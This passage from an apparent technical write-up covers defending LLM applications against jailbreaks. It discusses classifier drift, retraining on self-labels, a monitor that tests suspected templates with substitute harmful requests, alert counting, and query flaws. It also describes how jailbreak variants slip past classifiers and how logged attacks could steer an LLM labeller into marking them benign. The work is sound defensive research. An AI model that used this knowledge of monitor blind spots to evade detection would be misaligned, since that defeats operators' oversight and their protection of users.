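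The other 900 or so come from Shen and colleagues' collection. Piet and colleagues relabelled that data because many of its jailbreaks had no payload or worked for only one purpose. They then gave every jailbreak without a payload a different harmful request, so that a classifier couldn't learn to recognise a few common requests.

A small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, was fine-tuned on the first month of data and then left unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months because of drift, a gradual change in the prompts that a classifier receives. In this case, new jailbreaks became popular as older ones became less common.

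The dataset can't show how often attacks repeat in real traffic, because the researchers chose the number of jailbreaks per day and estimated each template's popularity from votes. It also can't be used to test the same-prompt rule, since the simulated jailbreaks have no senders. Exact counting would find almost no repetition, because nearly every prompt has its own payload. Counting templates would find much more, because the 3,000 simulated prompts contain about 40 copies of each template on average.

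The error rates may also be lower than they would be in a real application. The payloads come from collections of harmful requests and the benign prompts from ordinary chats, so the classifier could have learned to recognise harmful requests as well as jailbreak templates. Harmless questions about jailbreaks would be a harder test.

### Retraining on its own labels

A developer can deal with drift by adding new prompts to the training data, but labelling them all by hand is expensive. Piet and colleagues used human labels only for the first month. After that, they let the classifier label each week's prompts, treated those labels as correct and retrained it on all the data so far. They compared this with never retraining and with retraining on correct labels every week.

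| Method | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Retraining the classifier on its own labels worked as well as retraining it on correct ones because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week, the classifier still detected most of the new versions, and retraining on them helped it detect the next week's.

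At a 0.1% false positive rate, weekly retraining would raise the number of attacks caught in the million-prompt example from 958 to 997. Precision would rise only from 49% to 50%, because the 999 false alarms would remain.

The method was less reliable with only one week of human labels. The retrained classifier couldn't reach a 0.1% false positive rate. At 1%, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% without retraining and 99.8% with correct labels. The small loss from retraining could be chance, because the researchers ran this experiment only once. But the classifier did worse with its own labels than with correct ones, which suggests that when a classifier starts with too little data, retraining reinforces some of its mistakes.

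Retraining less often also reduced detection. After one week of human labels, monthly retraining caught 95.6% at a 0.3% false positive rate, compared with 97.3% for weekly retraining. With a full month of human labels, using only the half of the data that the classifier was least sure about lowered detection from 99.8% to 97.8% at a 1% false positive rate.

### Testing a suspected template with other payloads

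A classifier that labels its own training data can't learn a new kind of jailbreak if it labels every example as benign. Piet and colleagues therefore built a monitor that tests what a prompt does, whatever its wording:

1. A moderation system checks the application's response. The monitor goes on only if the response looks harmful.
2. A language model splits the prompt into a template and a payload.
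3. The monitor inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a test model.
4. The moderation system checks the ten responses. If they contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor labels the prompt as a jailbreak.

Checking for different kinds of harm in the responses rules out some false alarms. If a long story leads the model to give the same violent answer whatever the new request is, all ten responses contain only violence. If the model refuses the new requests, the original response probably came from a weakness in the model rather than from the template.

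At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response and 81.5% of all attempts. The paper's introduction misprints the miss rate, 4.1%, as the detection rate. The monitor was less accurate than the retrained classifier on the main dataset but better at finding two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that the dataset didn't contain. Among those that produced harmful responses, it caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the classifier caught 10% and 14%.

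The monitor runs after the model has responded, so it can't block the first attempt. It also needs the full prompt and response, and up to ten more responses for each suspected prompt.

### Four methods side by side

| | Exact counts | Near-copy counts | Keyword rules | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Miss it | Miss it, unless it resembles earlier prompts | Catch it if it contains a listed phrase | Can catch it |
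| New wording | Start a new count | Keep counting if the text is similar enough | Miss it if the listed phrase has changed | Often catch it, but miss more over time |
| Single attacker | Detect repeated copies, if the defender counts requests | Also detect variations | Check each prompt separately | Check each prompt separately |
| Labels needed | None for counting, but someone must read the results | A few matching pairs, to set the similarity limit | One known attack, and many harmless prompts for testing | Usually thousands of labelled prompts |
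| Cost | One hash per prompt | About 100 hashes or one embedding per prompt, plus the search | Little computing, but regular work for an analyst | One run of a model per prompt |
| Explainability | Identical text and a list of senders | A group of similar texts | The phrase that matched | Usually only a score |
| Data kept | Hash, user ID and time | Fingerprints or embeddings as well | The name of the rule, and text for testing | The score, and labelled text for retraining |

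Waibl and colleagues found that PIGuard, a small classifier, took 0.21 seconds per prompt and cost about two cents per 1,000 prompts. A general model used as a judge was slower, and the most advanced commercial models cost between ten and a hundred times as much. A company that buys a classifier still needs some labels from its own traffic to set the threshold, but it doesn't need thousands.

Most classifiers don't explain their scores, but a developer can design one that does. Nguyen and colleagues use the four ratings as an intermediate step, so an instructor can see, for example, that a message scored badly for medical relevance but well for professionalism.

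A classifier needs a prompt's text only while scoring it, but analysts usually want to keep the text longer. *The invisible attack surface* (Raae_ and Chavarria, 2025) advises Microsoft's customers to turn on the setting that adds prompt text to security alerts, because analysts need it as evidence. The stored text would then include prompts the classifier flagged by mistake.

### Counting a classifier's alerts

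Counting can be combined with classifiers, since counting uses information from many requests and a classifier reads the text of each. The simplest way is to count the alerts each user or address causes. singhabhi describes a rule for three or more injection attempts within ten minutes from similar addresses.

The published query instead counts alerts for each exact address and calendar day, so three alerts spread over 20 hours can trigger it. It can also miss a burst that crosses midnight, just as the same-prompt rule can miss one that crosses from one hour to the next. To match the description more closely, the query could drop the grouping by day, look back ten minutes and run every minute.

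Requiring several alerts before flagging a user can remove most false positives. Suppose 50,000 users each send 20 harmless prompts a day, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That produces 1,000 false alerts a day. If errors are independent, the chance that a given user gets three or more in a day is about one in 900,000, so a three-alert rule would wrongly flag one user about every 18 days. At a 1% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 50 users a day. A user who sends five attacks, each with an 80% chance of being caught, has a 94% chance of reaching three alerts.

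False positives cluster by user. A novelist who writes about criminals, or a teacher who quotes jailbreaks in a security course, may trigger an alert with every message. Someone who resends a wrongly flagged prompt twice also reaches three alerts. Counting the distinct prompt hashes among a user's alerts fixes the resending problem, but a person still has to review the novelist's messages.

Addresses are less reliable than user IDs because many people can share one. If an office sends 1,000 harmless prompts a day through one address, the rule has an 8% chance of wrongly flagging that address each day, even at a 0.1% false positive rate.

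A second rule from singhabhi is meant to flag users whose prompts fail three safety checks within an hour. But its query groups the failures by session, address and server as well as by user, so the count never exceeds one for someone who starts a new conversation for each attempt. Grouping by user and application alone would count all the attempts together.

singhabhi also suggests combining application logs with Defender's alerts, on the grounds that confidence is very high when both flag the same user. The published query matches them by application instead of by user, and it includes requests that passed every check. A single alert could therefore list everyone who used the application in that hour, at critical severity. Matching on the user ID and keeping only failed checks would produce what the post describes.

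### Counting groups that the classifier passed

A classifier normally gives identical prompts the same score. If ten users send the same text and the classifier flags every copy, the ten flags amount to one judgement about the text, and a mistake in that judgement would affect all ten.

A classifier can also miss many near-copies of a prompt at once. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on 500 prompts that used the same kind of jailbreak with different endings. With Llama 3, MTK caught one of the 500 at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, although it usually scored them higher than benign prompts. With Llama 2, it caught 11% at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The prompts' scores were so similar that a small change in the threshold determined whether MTK caught most of them.

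Counting can find attacks that a classifier misses, but only if the prompts are similar to each other. In the million-prompt example, a classifier with 98% detection misses 20 attacks. If 20 people sent those attacks using the same template, a near-copy count would show a single group with 20 users.

To search for such groups, the application can log the classifier's score beside the prompt hash or group label. The repaired same-prompt rule can then compute the highest score in each group and return groups with at least five users and no score above the threshold. Most of these groups will still be harmless, so the analyst should remove allowlisted texts and review new ones first.

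Defenders can also use groups with mixed results to correct either the classifier or the grouping. If a classifier flags 150 near-copies and passes 50, an analyst can read a few of each. The 50 may be attacks whose payloads lowered the score, or they may be a different text that was included because the similarity limit was too loose.

The monitor that tests templates could also work on groups of prompts. If 200 prompts share a template, testing it once takes ten responses, while testing every prompt separately takes 2,000. Counts would determine which templates to test, and the test would show whether they work as jailbreaks.

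### Labelling groups for retraining

Groups also make labelling faster. An analyst who confirms that 200 near-copies are attacks gets 200 training examples with varied payloads from one decision. A wrong decision, or a group that contains two unrelated texts, can add just as many wrong labels, so the analyst should read several prompts from different parts of the group before labelling it.

The developer should keep each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. If 160 copies of a template go into training and the other 40 into the test, a good result shows only that the classifier recognises a template it was trained on. Limiting the number of copies from each group also prevents one popular jailbreak from dominating the training data.

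Learning one attack can make a detector worse at catching others. MTK compares each prompt with a set of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with examples of the jailbreak it kept missing. With Llama 3, detection of that jailbreak rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 kinds fell from 79% to 73%. With another model, Mistral, detection fell for both the target jailbreak and the others, whose average dropped from 47% to 10%. Other classifiers learn differently, but a developer should test any new version on older attacks before using it.

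If a company uses a language model to do the labelling, the logged text is untrusted input to that model, and some of it consists of attacks designed to make a model follow instructions. A prompt that caused the labelling model to label it benign could train the classifier to pass similar prompts. Piet and colleagues instruct the model that splits their prompts to analyse each jailbreak and not respond to it. This instruction helps, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow it.

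The labelling model should therefore have no tools and no access to other data, and the program should accept only a fixed set of labels from it. The developer can mix in prompts with known correct labels to check whether the model is still labelling accurately. A person should review any group before its labels go into the training data, especially a group that the model labels benign although many new users sent it.
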